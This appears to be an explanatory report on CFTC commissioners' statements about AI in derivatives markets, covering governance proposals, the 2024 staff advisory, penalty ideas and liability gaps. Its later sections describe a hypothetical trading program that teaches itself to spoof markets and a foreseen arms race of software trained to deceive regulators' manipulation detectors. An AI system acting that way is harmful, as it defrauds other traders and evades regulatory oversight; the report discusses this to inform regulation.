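# What CFTC commissioners have said about AI risk and regulation

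## The CFTC, its commissioners and the weight of their statements

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) is the US federal agency that regulates derivatives markets. A derivative is a contract, such as a future, an option or a swap, whose value depends on the price of something else. Since 2023 the agency's commissioners have given speeches, testimony and written statements on how artificial intelligence could harm these markets and what the CFTC should do about it. Some of those statements came from a chair, who could order staff to act, and others from commissioners who had one vote in five and could not give such orders.

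The CFTC oversees futures contracts, which a corn farmer, for example, can use to protect against a fall in prices. In May, a farmer who expects to harvest 5,000 bushels in the autumn sells a December futures contract, which is a promise to deliver 5,000 bushels in December at a price agreed now, say $4.50 a bushel. If corn has dropped to $4.00 by then, the crop brings in $20,000 instead of $22,500, but the farmer gains $2,500 on the contract, which makes up the difference. The buyer of the contract, who might be a cereal maker that feared a price rise or a trading firm with no use for corn, loses $2,500. Most traders close out their contracts before delivery and keep the gain or pay the loss.

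An exchange brings the two sides together, a broker places the orders, and a clearing house guarantees that the winner gets paid. The CFTC registers and supervises these firms under the Commodity Exchange Act (CEA), which also bans fraud and manipulation in the markets. Counsel Stack's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission* gives the agency's mission as protecting the public from "fraud, manipulation, and abusive practices" in futures and options. That older wording leaves out swaps, most of which Congress put under the agency's authority after the 2008 financial crisis. Until then, banks and companies had negotiated them privately. Rostin Behnam, who chaired the agency until January 2025, described its method as three pillars in his farewell speech, *Keynote Address of Chairman Rostin Behnam* (2025): the industry polices itself, the agency oversees it directly, and enforcement lawyers bring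 cases against those who break the rules.

Automated trading and AI were in these markets long before 2023. According to a CFTC release (2024) on the work of one of its expert panels, financial firms have used AI for more than two decades in jobs such as risk management, fraud detection and testing trading strategies on past data. A primer the agency published in 2019 already covered algorithmic trading, margin calculations, compliance checks and customer service. Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code, prompted the new statements. The panel worried that such a model can make things up, that people can use it to fake documents or voices, and that a firm may not know what data lay behind an answer. A firm that lets a generative model shape its trades could end up with a strategy it doesn't fully understand or control.

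### Who spoke, and from which seat

Under the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 140.10*, the commission is supposed to have a chair and four other commissioners, with no more than three members from one party. The president appoints them with the Senate's consent for five-year terms, one of which ends each year. The members decide by majority vote, either at a meeting or on paper. Under the rule in FindLaw's *Disposition of business by seriatim Commission consideration*, members voting on paper receive the documents and each record a vote, but any one of them can force the commission to take up the item at a meeting instead. An ordinary commissioner can therefore delay a decision but needs other members' support to get one made.

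Six people matter for the record on AI.

| Commissioner | Party | Office | Left the commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rostin Behnam | Democrat | Chair until January 2025 | February 2025 |
| Christy Goldsmith Romero | Democrat | Commissioner; sponsor of the Technology Advisory Committee | May 2025 |
| Kristin Johnson | Democrat | Commissioner; sponsor of the Market Risk Advisory Committee | September 2025 |
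| Summer Mersinger | Republican | Commissioner | May 2025 |
| Caroline Pham | Republican | Commissioner; acting chair from January 2025 | December 2025 |
| Michael Selig | Republican | Chair since 22 December 2025 | In office |

The first five served together through 2023 and 2024, when most of the statements on AI appeared. All five had left within a year. Before joining the CFTC, Selig was chief counsel of the cryptocurrency task force at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stocks and bonds. The Senate confirmed him on 18 December 2025, according to Mondo Visione's *Michael Selig Sworn In As 16th CFTC Chairman*.

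He has been the only commissioner since, and four of the five seats remain empty in early December 2026. That may change within weeks. The president formally nominated Nathan Anonick, a Republican, on 12 November (The White House, 2026, *Nominations Sent to the Senate*). The Senate's agriculture committee unanimously approved Anonick and a Democrat, Matthew Rowland, on 30 November (Marquez, 2026, *CFTC nominations advance to full Senate following committee approval*). If the full Senate doesn't confirm them before a new Congress convenes on 3 January, the nominations expire and the president must submit new ones.

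Johnson may return to financial regulation as an SEC commissioner. Law360's *Former CFTC Commissioner Among Trump's Picks For SEC* reported in November that the president had chosen her for a Democratic seat. The Senate's banking committee backed her 24–0 on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Banking Committee Advances Johnson, Levine to Full Senate Vote* (2026).

### From a speech to a binding rule

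A speech is the weakest form an official position can take. The speaker needs no one else's agreement, and the speech binds no one. CFTC commissioners usually say near the start that the views are their own and not those of the Commission or its staff. This disclaimer accurately describes the speech's legal standing, though listeners tend to skip over it as boilerplate.

Some statements lack the disclaimer. *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson* (Johnson, 2024), which sets out her ideas on AI for the Technology Advisory Committee meeting of 2 May 2024, has none, but her wording shows that she was asking the commission to act. She said "I have called for the Commission to adopt" a framework for AI risks, and "I have advocated for heightened penalties" for people who deliberately use AI to commit fraud or manipulation. With five members sitting, she needed two more votes for a majority.

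CoinGeek, a news site on digital currencies, then covered her remarks under a headline that credited the CFTC itself with proposing heightened penalties. The article's first sentence correctly attributed the proposal to a commissioner, but anyone who read only the headline would have thought the agency had begun the process of raising fines. "Proposes" was a poor choice of verb because in American administrative law a proposed rule is a text that an agency has formally put out for comment. The article also called the penalties the first of Johnson's three proposals, but her own list began with the framework, which the article left out.

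The headline writer is not solely to blame. Johnson's statement has a section headed "Greater Details on Commission-Led Proposals", which makes the three ideas in it look like agency policy when they are her own. An earlier heading correctly says "Commissioner-Led". This is also only one headline, so it shows how easily the mistake can happen, not that the press in general got the story wrong.

An advisory committee's report carries more weight than a speech. The CFTC had five of these committees in 2024, made up largely of people from outside the agency, and a commissioner sponsors each one. The members have to agree on what to send to the commission, but the commission doesn't have to accept any of it, and the agency states that committee views are not necessarily its own.

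Still, a sponsor can do a good deal through a committee. The Technology Advisory Committee (TAC) dates from 1999 and had gone dormant when Goldsmith Romero revived it in September 2022. She brought in AI specialists, put AI on the agenda of every meeting and created the subcommittee that drafted the TAC's May 2024 report on responsible AI. Johnson made similar use of the Market Risk Advisory Committee (MRAC), which deals with systemic risk, the danger that trouble at one firm spreads through the financial system. Early in 2024 she set up an MRAC subcommittee on the future of finance, which met in public on 15 March and adopted a work plan. It would draft a survey that the commission could send to firms about their use of AI, and it might recommend guidance or rules where it found gaps. A committee is probably the best way for a commissioner other than the chair to exert influence, because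 it produces a document in other people's names.

A request for comment (RFC) is a published set of questions that the public may choose to answer. Staff can issue one without a commission vote, and it binds nobody. CFTC staff issued the request on AI in January 2024, although Johnson called it "the Commission's" in her statement. Her own staff had worked on it with a task force of senior officials and division directors.

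A staff advisory carries enough weight to matter to a compliance department. Staff write it, again without a vote, to remind firms how existing rules apply to something new. It creates no new duty, but it shows a firm how the people who examine its books read the duties it already has. A firm that ignored the December 2024 staff advisory on AI would have a harder time claiming later to be surprised. A chair can have staff write an advisory, and a new chair can just as easily have them withdraw it.

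Only the last two forms, proposed and final rules, require a vote of the commissioners. A majority must vote to publish a proposed rule and invite comment. The proposal is not binding during the comment period. The commissioners must vote again to make it final, and it then has the force of law for every firm it covers. The CFTC can bring a case against a firm that breaks the rule, and a firm that thinks the commission overstepped can challenge the rule in court. Undoing a final rule generally requires the same slow procedure as making one, which is a large part of why it outlasts the commissioners who voted for it.

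### What a chair can do alone

The chair's vote on a rule counts the same as any other commissioner's, but the chair also runs the agency. With some exceptions, the Commodity Exchange Act gives the chair the agency's "executive and administrative functions", including the appointment and supervision of personnel (1997 text, Justia). According to a 2015 CFTC document, the executive director handles money and management "by delegation of the Chairman".

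Behnam's farewell speech gives a good idea of how a chair can use that power. He created a staff task force on AI, which spent months talking to firms, AI suppliers and other regulators before staff issued the December 2024 advisory. Under him the agency hired a new chief data officer and named its first chief AI officer. He also chose what the commission would vote on. In early 2023 he set out a two-year agenda of roughly 30 regulatory and policy matters, and by his own count the commission finished about two-thirds of the initial list. Another commissioner's draft rule is unlikely to reach a vote if the chair has no interest in it.

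In her statement, Johnson also called for two task forces, one to pursue AI fraud and another to bring the CFTC together with the SEC, the Federal Reserve and other financial regulators. She could only urge the agency to create them. A 2024 text that mentions a CFTC "task force" on AI may therefore refer to Behnam's, which had staff, or to one that Johnson had only requested.

For most of the CFTC's history, the chair ran the staff but needed other commissioners' votes to pass rules. Since December 2025 the chair has been the only voter. In April 2026 Selig told lawmakers that he was prepared to finalise rules by himself and would not hold up the agency's work while seats stayed empty, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFTC Chairman Set to Adopt Rules Solo as Panel Vacancies Persist* (2026).

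Whether the law lets a sole commissioner make rules is open to some argument. Mondaq's *Can there be only one*, a legal commentary, says that one commissioner keeps the commission's full authority because the CFTC has no minimum quorum. The statute also says that a vacancy "shall not impair the right of the remaining Commissioners" to use all the commission's powers. But *Can Crypto Count on the CFTC?*, a post by broganlaw, reports an objection from a commentator named DeWitt. A separate CFTC regulation lets a single senior commissioner take certain emergency actions, which typically exclude rulemaking, and it would be odd for the agency to grant such limited powers if one person could already make rules. The vacancy clause looks like the stronger text, since it deals directly with empty seats and a statute outranks a regulation. A firm that disliked one of Selig's rules could still raise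 the objection in court, though it is perhaps a weak argument.

Selig's remarks are a better guide to what the agency will do than any single commissioner's were in 2024, because he can propose a rule alone, while Behnam needed the support of two colleagues. Selig's speeches, like Behnam's, are still not binding.

If the Senate confirms both nominees, the commission will have three members, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Agriculture Committee Advances Two CFTC Nominees as Blockchain Association Urges Confirmation* (2026). Selig will then need one of the new members' votes to pass a rule. The Government in the Sunshine Act, a federal law on open meetings, stops a majority of commissioners from discussing agency business in private without public notice. The trade association FIA (2018) explained that any two members of a full commission can talk freely, but any two members of a three-member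 commission are a majority. Selig therefore could not discuss an idea about AI privately with either of the other members without public notice.

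## Proposed requirements for firms that use AI

Christy Goldsmith Romero asked the CFTC to consider requiring regulated firms to follow set practices when they use AI. Kristin Johnson preferred a framework based on broad principles. Rostin Behnam had staff remind firms of existing rules. None of this produced a binding rule on AI, and Michael Selig returned to the question in 2026.

### Goldsmith Romero's argument

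Goldsmith Romero (2024), in *Opening Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero*, told the Technology Advisory Committee (TAC) on 8 January that regulators should look for ways to hold the people and organisations behind an AI system accountable for it. She suggested governance requirements, which cover how a firm decides to use a system and who takes responsibility for it. These could protect against someone "blindly deploying" a tool that then causes harm. Six months earlier, in *Opening Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero at the Technology Advisory Committee* (2023), she had only asked how firms make such decisions and who makes them.

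Suppose a broker buys a model to set margin, the collateral that customers must put up against possible losses, and the model sets it too low. Under a governance requirement, a particular manager would have had to approve the model, and the CFTC could ask that manager why. The manager couldn't explain much without being able to see how the model reaches its results, so accountability depends on transparency. Goldsmith Romero wanted transparency both when a firm designs and first uses a system and later on, so that people could catch bad results before they did damage.

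To define how much checking is enough, she turned to the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems. She asked a TAC subcommittee to consider recommending that the CFTC "impose best practices for AI", such as NIST's. A firm can ignore voluntary guidance without breaking a rule, but if the CFTC made the guidance mandatory, it could act against a firm that skipped the checks even if the firm's AI hadn't yet hurt anyone.

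The *Opening Statement of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero* (2024), for the TAC's meeting of 2 May, mentions that the Treasury consulted 42 financial institutions and learned that some were already drawing on the NIST framework. She didn't say how many of the 42 did so, or how many of them the CFTC regulates. Requiring a practice that firms have already adopted voluntarily imposes little burden on them, but it is also less urgent.

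### What the Technology Advisory Committee recommended

The TAC published its answer the same day. The report's drafters included IBM's head of AI ethics, a computer scientist from the University of Michigan, a co-founder of a stock-trading firm and a policy director from the advocacy group Better Markets. They defined responsible AI by five properties, which the CFTC set out in its release:

- **Fairness:** the system does not make discriminatory decisions or recommendations.
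- **Robustness:** attacks do not upset its performance.
- **Transparency:** its developers share how they built it and what tests they ran.
- **Explainability:** it can give users, auditors and regulators an account of what led to a particular output.
- **Privacy:** it protects people's personal information.

Transparency does not guarantee explainability. A supplier could give a broker every test result for a margin model, and the broker might still be unable to tell a customer why the margin on a corn position doubled overnight.

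The committee made five recommendations to the CFTC:

1. Hold a public roundtable, and have staff ask regulated firms what kinds of AI they use and for what.
2. Consider adopting an AI risk management framework for the sector, in line with NIST's.
3. Make an inventory of existing regulations that bear on AI, look for gaps, and consider guidance or rules to deal with them.
4. Bring its AI policies into line with those of the SEC, the Treasury and other agencies.
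5. Send staff to domestic and international discussions of AI, and find money for technical expertise.

The second recommendation came closest to what Goldsmith Romero had asked for, and the committee named a proposed CFTC rule as one possible outcome. But it advised the CFTC not to add a list of AI risks to its existing risk management rules, "at least initially", and to develop standards for how each firm governs its AI instead. A list might require a dealer to show that it had dealt with specific risks such as invented outputs and biased data, while a governance standard would require it to identify the risks its own systems pose and put someone in charge of them. A governance standard would probably stay relevant for longer, because few people in 2019 would have thought to list a chatbot's invented facts as a risk.

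Governance inside each firm does little about another danger in the report, that many firms will rely on similar models. Suppose twenty funds use trading tools built on the same model, and a bad wheat export report comes out. The tools all produce the same signal, and the funds all sell wheat. The price drops, which triggers more selling, and it drops again. This is called herding, and it could happen even if every fund had an accountable manager, full documentation and a sensible reason for selling. Someone has to look across firms to detect this risk in advance. None of the five recommendations deals with herding directly, although the roundtable or the search for gaps could have addressed it.

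Goldsmith Romero sounded less hurried about rules in her farewell address at the Brookings Institution on 27 May 2025, which MeriTalk reported. She recalled that the TAC's experts didn't want to "step on the evolution of AI" and advised the agency to build up its own capacity and talk to firms before adopting rules. She still named governance requirements and the adoption of practices like NIST's as the two areas that needed attention. Preparing first is reasonable, since an agency that doesn't know which models firms run would struggle to write a good rule or check compliance. But neither she nor the committee said when the preparation would be finished.

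### Johnson's six principles

Johnson wanted a principles-based framework, in which rules state the result a firm must achieve and let the firm choose the method. Johnson (2024), in *Speech of Commissioner Kristin Johnson*, told the New York City Bar Association on 23 February that nobody could predict which technologies would exist in future. She therefore wanted the framework to cover trading technology in general. She offered six headings, and under one she gave the example of a trading program that learns that spoofing is profitable.

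Spoofing means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Suppose a program has to buy 10 corn contracts of 5,000 bushels each, and the price is $4.50 a bushel. It enters orders to sell 500 contracts at a slightly higher price. Other traders mistake these for a rush of sellers and drop their own prices to $4.49. The program buys its 10 contracts at that price, saving $500, and cancels the 500 sell orders. It could learn to do this without being told to cheat, by trying many patterns of orders and keeping the one that made money.

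Johnson used the example only under "compliance", but it can be run through all six.

| Heading | Johnson's question | The program that learns to spoof |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | Can people at the firm understand, explain and reproduce the trades? | Staff should be able to find out why it offered to sell 500 contracts when it wanted to buy 10. |
| Risk | What controls are in place, and could similar technology at many firms endanger the market? | The firm could cap order sizes. Rivals with the same software might find that their programs learn the same trick. |
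| Compliance | What keeps the technology within the rules? | The firm could block the pattern, or train the program so that spoofing earns it nothing. |
| Oversight | Do managers understand enough to supervise? | A manager should ask why the program cancels nearly all its sell orders, even in a profitable month. |
| Market responsibility | Has the cost of technology, or access to it, let a few firms dominate? | This has little bearing on a single spoofing program. |
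| Notice and explainability | Do members get notice and reasons when a self-regulatory body uses AI to oversee them? | If an exchange's own AI flags the orders, the exchange should be able to tell the firm why. |

Johnson's headings on intelligibility and oversight largely overlap with Goldsmith Romero's transparency and accountability. Johnson also asked about the market as a whole, including herding. She pointed to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when major share indices fell 5–6% within minutes and then recovered. CFTC and SEC staff later concluded that automated programs reacting to one another can quickly drain a market of willing buyers and sellers.

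The six requirements would need a lot of work to become rules, though. It is unclear how much a manager must understand for it to count as "sufficient", so a firm couldn't be sure in advance that it complied, and a CFTC examiner would have trouble proving that it didn't. Johnson seems to have known this, as she called the list the beginning of an outline and asked for public input.

Johnson was more specific elsewhere. *Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson Statement on the CFTC RFC on AI* (2024) quotes a recommendation from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, that firms name a senior person to approve an AI system's first use and major updates. An examiner could quickly check whether a firm had done this. In *Keynote Remarks by Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson at NYU AI Convening* (2024), delivered on 10 April, she proposed adding questions about AI to the questionnaire the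 CFTC uses in its annual examinations of firms' systems.

Johnson also named eight members for the inter-agency task force she had called for:

- the CFTC
- the SEC
- the Federal Reserve System
- the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks
- the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau
- the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation
- the Federal Housing Finance Agency
- the National Credit Union Administration

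The group would have helped the AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, develop guidelines and tests for AI in finance, and would have reviewed the institute's proposals. A bank that also deals in swaps answers to several of these agencies, so conflicting definitions of AI or duplicate reports would be a nuisance for it. Neither the task force nor the six-part framework existed when Johnson left in September 2025.

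### From the request for comment to the staff advisory

Behnam began by gathering information. He announced a staff task force on AI in November 2023, and on 25 January 2024 staff published a request for comment. It asked how to define AI, where firms used it, and what risks it carried, including manipulation, weak governance, poor data, bias, models that nobody can explain and dependence on a few suppliers (CFTC, 2024). The public had until 24 April to reply.

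The next day, in *Keynote of Chairman Rostin Behnam at the ABA Business Law Section*, Behnam (2024) explained the request by referring to *Gran Turismo*, a film about a video gamer who becomes a racing driver. He said that in a real car "you can't hit the reset button when you spin out or crash". He wanted to understand how firms used AI before deciding whether the CFTC needed new regulation, guidance or anything else.

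The request drew 26 responses, according to Histed, Isaac and Valente in *CFTC Staff Takes a "Measured First Step" in Artificial Intelligence*. Those are few responses from which to judge a whole industry, though staff could also draw on their own talks with firms. On 5 December 2024, four CFTC divisions issued an advisory saying that they expected every regulated firm to assess the risks of using AI and to update its policies, controls and systems where existing rules required this (CFTC staff, 2024). They also expected firms to review a new AI system for compliance before adopting it, as they would any other major change.

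The rest of the advisory covers the main types of firm. An exchange that uses AI to predict incoming trades and set aside computing power for them must still run an open and competitive market, and one that uses AI to look for abusive trading must still keep enough compliance staff. Exchanges and clearing houses must tell the CFTC in advance about major changes to automated systems that could affect reliability or security. A clearing house that buys AI from a supplier remains responsible for what the supplier does. Brokers that use AI to keep track of customers' money must still keep that money separate from their own, and dealers that use it to collect margin must confirm that it works. Staff added that they might raise AI in routine examinations.

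All the duties in the staff advisory already existed, and CFTC staff described it as neither a checklist nor a substitute for a firm's own risk assessment. Behnam (2024), in *Statement of Chairman Rostin Behnam on the Staff Advisory*, called it "a measured first step" and an example of the agency's technology-neutral approach, which applies the same duties whatever tool a firm uses. He stepped down as chairman the following month, before taking any further step. A law-firm commentary on JD Supra called the document "placeholder guidance" and described most of it as an effort to keep up momentum.

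In a statement that the CFTC published the same day, Johnson wrote that the advisory warned firms against "AI washing" (exaggerating or inventing their use of AI), but the advisory doesn't mention it.

### Do existing duties already cover AI?

Existing duties already cover many uses of AI. If a fund operator uses a generative model to write customers' account statements and the model invents a balance, the statement is wrong and the operator has broken the rules on statements. The CFTC doesn't need to know anything about the model to establish this. Existing duties work well when they apply to a result like this, or when they explicitly state that a firm can't outsource its responsibility, as the clearing house rule does.

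Caroline Pham, then a Republican commissioner, favored starting with existing methods and recommended no new ones, though she did not rule out AI-specific rules. In *Opening Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham before the Technology Advisory Committee*, Pham (2024) said financial firms had used forms of AI for years under regulators' supervision. She recommended the controls they already apply to algorithmic trading and to operational risks such as cyberattacks and failing suppliers. She thought model risk management was key. In banking, that generally means having people who didn't build a model test it before use and then compare its outputs with actual outcomes.

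Summer Mersinger, the other Republican, had been a little more open to change. In *Statement by Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger before the Technology Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023), she concluded that AI was "here now" and that the CFTC might need to look again at whether its regulations remained fit for purpose, though she didn't say which ones. Much of the statement is about what her children thought of AI. Her ten-year-old asked whether a computer would name Patrick Mahomes as the best quarterback because it was true or because it knew he was the boy's favourite, a question that also applies to a trading adviser's chatbot.

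Defining AI is perhaps the biggest obstacle to an AI rule. The CFTC's advisory uses the definition in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. Read literally, that includes pricing software from the 1990s. A rule based on it would apply to nearly everything a modern trading firm does, while a definition limited to today's generative models might be out of date before the rule took effect. Johnson partly concedes this difficulty by wanting to cover trading technology "regardless of form".

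Supporters of new rules have a better case where a firm can't inspect the model it uses. The firm will find it hard to meet its duty to manage risk if the supplier won't reveal what data went into the product. The CFTC release on the TAC report says the agency might have to propose rules or guidance for this situation, to balance the supplier's trade secrets against the firm's need to manage and report its own data. Herding is another gap in the existing rules, since every firm involved may be meeting its duties. The spoofing program shows a third gap, because the ban on spoofing depends on the trader's intent.

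The advisory doesn't settle these harder cases. It doesn't discuss bias or explainability, although staff had asked the public about both in January. In effect, it provides part of the inventory of existing rules relevant to AI that the TAC recommended, but not the search for gaps that was supposed to follow. Existing duties look adequate for false statements, bad records and failures at suppliers, but weaker for opaque models and for risks that arise only when many firms act alike.

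### Selig and the prospect of new rules

On 24 March 2026, Selig launched an Innovation Task Force, led by his senior adviser Michael Passalacqua. According to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Chairman Selig Announces Formation Of New Innovation Task Force* (2026), it is meant to help develop "a clear regulatory framework" for crypto assets, AI and autonomous systems, and prediction markets, where people trade contracts on the outcome of events. The launch itself created no rules, as TradeInformer's *CFTC launches Innovation Task Force covering crypto, AI and prediction markets* noted.

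Selig went further than Behnam had. *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon* (Corso, 2026) reported on 12 May that the agency might introduce regulations on the use of AI by exchanges and other regulated firms. Selig was thinking particularly of software that trades or gives advice. He expected a wave of tools that would let people build trading strategies and get financial advice by chatting with a model, and he thought these would need guardrails, though he didn't want to stifle innovation. WatersTechnology's headline, *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*, was more definite than its article, which said only that the CFTC "may write new rules".

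Selig also replaced the TAC with an Innovation Advisory Committee, whose founding members include Shayne Coplan, founder of the prediction market Polymarket, and Tyler Winklevoss, who runs the crypto company Gemini (Bloomberg Government, *Crypto, Prediction Market Chiefs Gain Sway as CFTC Advisers*, 2026). Both have products to get approved, whereas the TAC's drafting group had included academics and a critic of the industry.

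The new committee first met on the afternoon of 20 August. The official notice, the CFTC's *Innovation Advisory Committee* (2026), listed AI as one of three main topics. The closest topic to AI in FIA's account of the discussion, *From perpetuals to compute futures* (2026), is compute derivatives, which are contracts on the price of the computing power that AI developers buy. These have little to do with how a broker should supervise a model. Selig announced a plan for crypto rules that day. If Congress failed to pass its pending bill on digital assets, he would have staff move quickly to propose rules under the CFTC's existing powers, according to Cooley's *CFTC’s Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026).

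Selig was still asking the industry for its views on AI in late October, at a public forum covered in Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. As of 5 December 2026, the CFTC does not appear to have proposed any rule on how firms use AI. On 3 December it did propose protections for retail traders. According to AiSeek's *CFTC proposes retail protections, including direct clearing access* (2026), these cover marketing, incentive schemes, access to clearing houses and the safekeeping of clearing members' property.

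## Penalties for misuse and liability for AI agents

Governance requirements do little to stop people who set out to cheat. Kristin Johnson wanted larger fines and a team of investigators to deal with them. Her proposal assumed that the offender intends to break the law, but intent is harder to find when a program learns to manipulate a market by itself or an AI agent trades for a customer.

### Johnson's call for heightened penalties

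In *Building A Regulatory Framework for AI in Financial Markets* (23 February 2024), Johnson (2024) asked the commission to consider "heightened penalties" for people who intentionally use AI to commit fraud, manipulate markets or evade the CFTC's rules. She meant civil monetary penalties, the fines in CFTC enforcement cases, which are separate from prison sentences and repayment to victims. She wanted to deter potential offenders by making clear beforehand that a scheme using AI "will not be worth the cost".

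Her main example was a theft she had described in a lecture the previous October (Johnson (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Future of Finance*). The manager of a Japanese company's Hong Kong branch took a call in which a cloned voice, imitating the director of the parent business, told him to transfer $35 million for an acquisition. He had spoken to the director often enough to know his voice, and emails appeared to confirm the deal, so he sent the money.

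The story shows how AI can defeat a sensible precaution, but it involves no derivatives and was probably outside the CFTC's jurisdiction. The fake investment schemes Johnson described in *Future-Proofing Financial Markets* (December 2024) are closer to the agency's work. She cited a December 2023 court order that required an unregistered trading adviser, its manager and a fund to pay more than $2.8 million over a currency fraud. According to the complaint, they had misled customers about their use of AI. It's unclear whether her penalty for using AI would have applied to lying about it.

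Johnson (2024) gave the proposal a legal basis in *Articulating an Agenda for Regulating AI* on 2 May 2024. She pointed out that the Commodity Exchange Act already ties a penalty to the gravity of the offence. Under the CFTC's enforcement manual, staff should weigh a violation's consequences and its effect on customers and the market. She argued that if AI makes a fraud larger or more sophisticated, it makes the offence graver. She also cited an October 2023 enforcement advisory that called for penalties high enough that firms wouldn't treat them as a cost of doing business.

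Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, had made a similar argument about criminal cases. Johnson quoted her promise to "seek stiffer sentences" for offences that AI makes much more dangerous. In the same speech, Monaco compared AI to a firearm, which brings a longer sentence because it makes a crime more dangerous. The comparison fits the CFTC only loosely, because the agency can't send anyone to prison and Johnson never specified how large a "heightened" penalty should be, whereas Congress wrote specific extra years into the federal gun laws.

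Johnson's proposal became easier to carry out over the year. In February she spoke of adopting a regulation, which would have needed two commission votes. By December she was asking for "a formal policy", which could be a few paragraphs in the enforcement manual. She also repeated her call for an AI Fraud Task Force and offered to develop it with the Division of Enforcement. It would have been internal to the CFTC, separate from the inter-agency task force she had also proposed.

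The commission adopted neither the penalty policy nor the fraud task force before Johnson left. In February 2025 Caroline Pham, then acting chair, reorganised the enforcement division's specialist task forces into two broad ones, one for complex fraud and the other for retail fraud and general enforcement.

### How large a fine can the CFTC already seek?

The CEA caps the penalty for each violation at a fixed sum or triple the offender's gain, whichever is larger. Congress set the fixed sum at $1 million for manipulation and, for most other violations, at $100,000 in court cases and $140,000 in cases before the commission. Inflation adjustments have raised these sums to roughly $1.5 million for manipulation and a little over $200,000 for the rest.

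Suppose a man posts a deepfake video of a famous investor, persuades 50 people to put $40,000 each into a fake corn futures fund, and keeps the $2 million. If a court treats this as one violation, it can fine him up to $6 million, triple his gain, and order him to repay his victims. If the CFTC proves a separate violation for each victim, triple the gain is only $120,000 per violation. The fixed sum is higher, so it applies instead, and the combined limit is more than $10 million. These limits would be the same if he had hired an actor instead of using a deepfake.

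A tougher policy could lead the CFTC to seek larger fines within that range. If it would normally settle this case for $2 million, adding 50% for deliberate use of AI would mean staff asked for $3 million. The commission could adopt such a policy without Congress, although a judge who heard the case would still decide the amount. Only a fine above the ceiling, which in this case is $6 million if there is one violation, would need a new law. Johnson's proposal was therefore mostly about discretion the CFTC already had.

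There is a decent argument for imposing fines closer to the legal maximum. Suppose a fraud brings in $2 million, and a fraudster whom the CFTC catches has to return the money and pay a fine. If the agency catches half of these fraudsters, any fine above $2 million makes the fraud unprofitable on average. If AI makes the fraud harder to trace and the agency catches only a quarter, fraudsters keep $2 million in three cases out of four, so the fine in the fourth has to exceed $6 million, which is the maximum for one violation. If the odds of getting caught are any lower, the maximum fine for a single violation won't deter a fraudster who goes by average profit.

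The same calculation makes a good case for Johnson's task force. Raising the odds of detection from a quarter back to a half would deter misuse as much as tripling the fine, and it would also deter people who expect to spend the money before anyone finds them.

The main objection to a special AI penalty is that the harm to victims doesn't depend on the tool used. A company that loses $35 million to a forged letter is no better off than one that loses it to a cloned voice. The existing manual already supports a bigger fine when AI makes a fraud bigger, and an extra fine in other cases would punish the choice of software. Johnson partly met this objection by tying the higher penalty to cases where AI increases an offence's "scope, sophistication, or potential damage". But with that limit, a separate AI penalty would add little to the existing manual except a warning.

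Defining AI is as difficult for a heightened penalty as it is for a rule governing firms. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to correct the spelling in his sales letters has intentionally used AI to commit fraud. Under a broad definition, nearly every online scam would qualify, so the heightened penalty would become standard.

Johnson did not name a multiplier, which also weakens the deterrent because a potential offender can't tell whether "heightened" means 10% more or three times as much. Even a modest published range would have been more useful, and it would have given other commissioners something definite to debate.

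### When a program manipulates without instructions

Higher fines don't help if the CFTC can't prove a violation. The law on fraud and manipulation generally requires proof of a person's state of mind, which lawyers call scienter. The trading program discussed earlier, which learns by itself to spoof, doesn't obviously have a state of mind.

Johnson (2024), in *Futureproofing Financial Markets*, told an industry conference on 25 April what the CFTC must prove in manipulation cases. Before 2010, it had to prove that the defendant could influence prices, that an artificial price existed, and that the defendant caused it and specifically intended to. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed that year, gave the agency a broader power, which it implemented through Rule 180.1. Under that rule, recklessness is enough. The CFTC defines recklessness as conduct so far below ordinary care that it is very hard to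 believe the person didn't know what they were doing.

Johnson's example of old-fashioned proof was Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London who flooded the Chicago Mercantile Exchange with sell orders for contracts on the S&P 500 share index. He cancelled the orders after they pushed the price down. Johnson said he made about $50 million before and after the 2010 Flash Crash. Sarao used an algorithm, but he had told programmers what he wanted. According to Johnson, he asked for a program that would work "in terms of me moving the market like we discussed", and wrote in an email that he wanted to "spoof" the market down.

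A program that learns to spoof by trial and error leaves no such email. Johnson quoted Michael Barr, Michael Wellman and their co-authors, who attribute the problem to "an autonomously developing algorithm's lack of any mental state attributable directly to a designer".

How far this protects the owner depends on what the owner knew. If a compliance officer sees that the program cancels nearly all its sell orders and lets it run because it is profitable, the CFTC has a good argument that the firm was reckless. The argument is weaker if the firm did no testing and never looked at what the program was doing. If the firm tested the program carefully and it started spoofing only after the market changed, the firm probably hasn't committed manipulation, even though the traders on the other side of its trades lost just as much.

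A registered broker can't rely entirely on this defence, because CFTC rules also require it to supervise its business diligently, and it can breach that duty unintentionally. The duty doesn't apply to some firms that trade only their own money, because they aren't registered.

Goldsmith Romero (2024) reports in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence, Cyber Resilience & Decentralized Finance* that Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, called the problem "an AI loophole". He had described it to a Senate committee before he spoke to the TAC in January 2024. Nelson (2024) reports in *Tech advisory committee begins to mull impact of AI* that Wellman thought intent was already hard to establish when the accused was human. He also foresaw an arms race in which regulators would train software to detect manipulation and others would train software to deceive the detectors, which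 could produce "super manipulators". Recklessness would also be harder to prove, because the owner of a program that had learned to evade detection might see nothing suspicious.

### The Warner-Kennedy bill

Goldsmith Romero thought a bill in Congress might offer a way to close the loophole. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, had introduced it at the end of 2023 to give the SEC new powers over AI. She told the TAC that the CFTC "might need comparable authority" and urged one of the TAC's subcommittees to consider the question.

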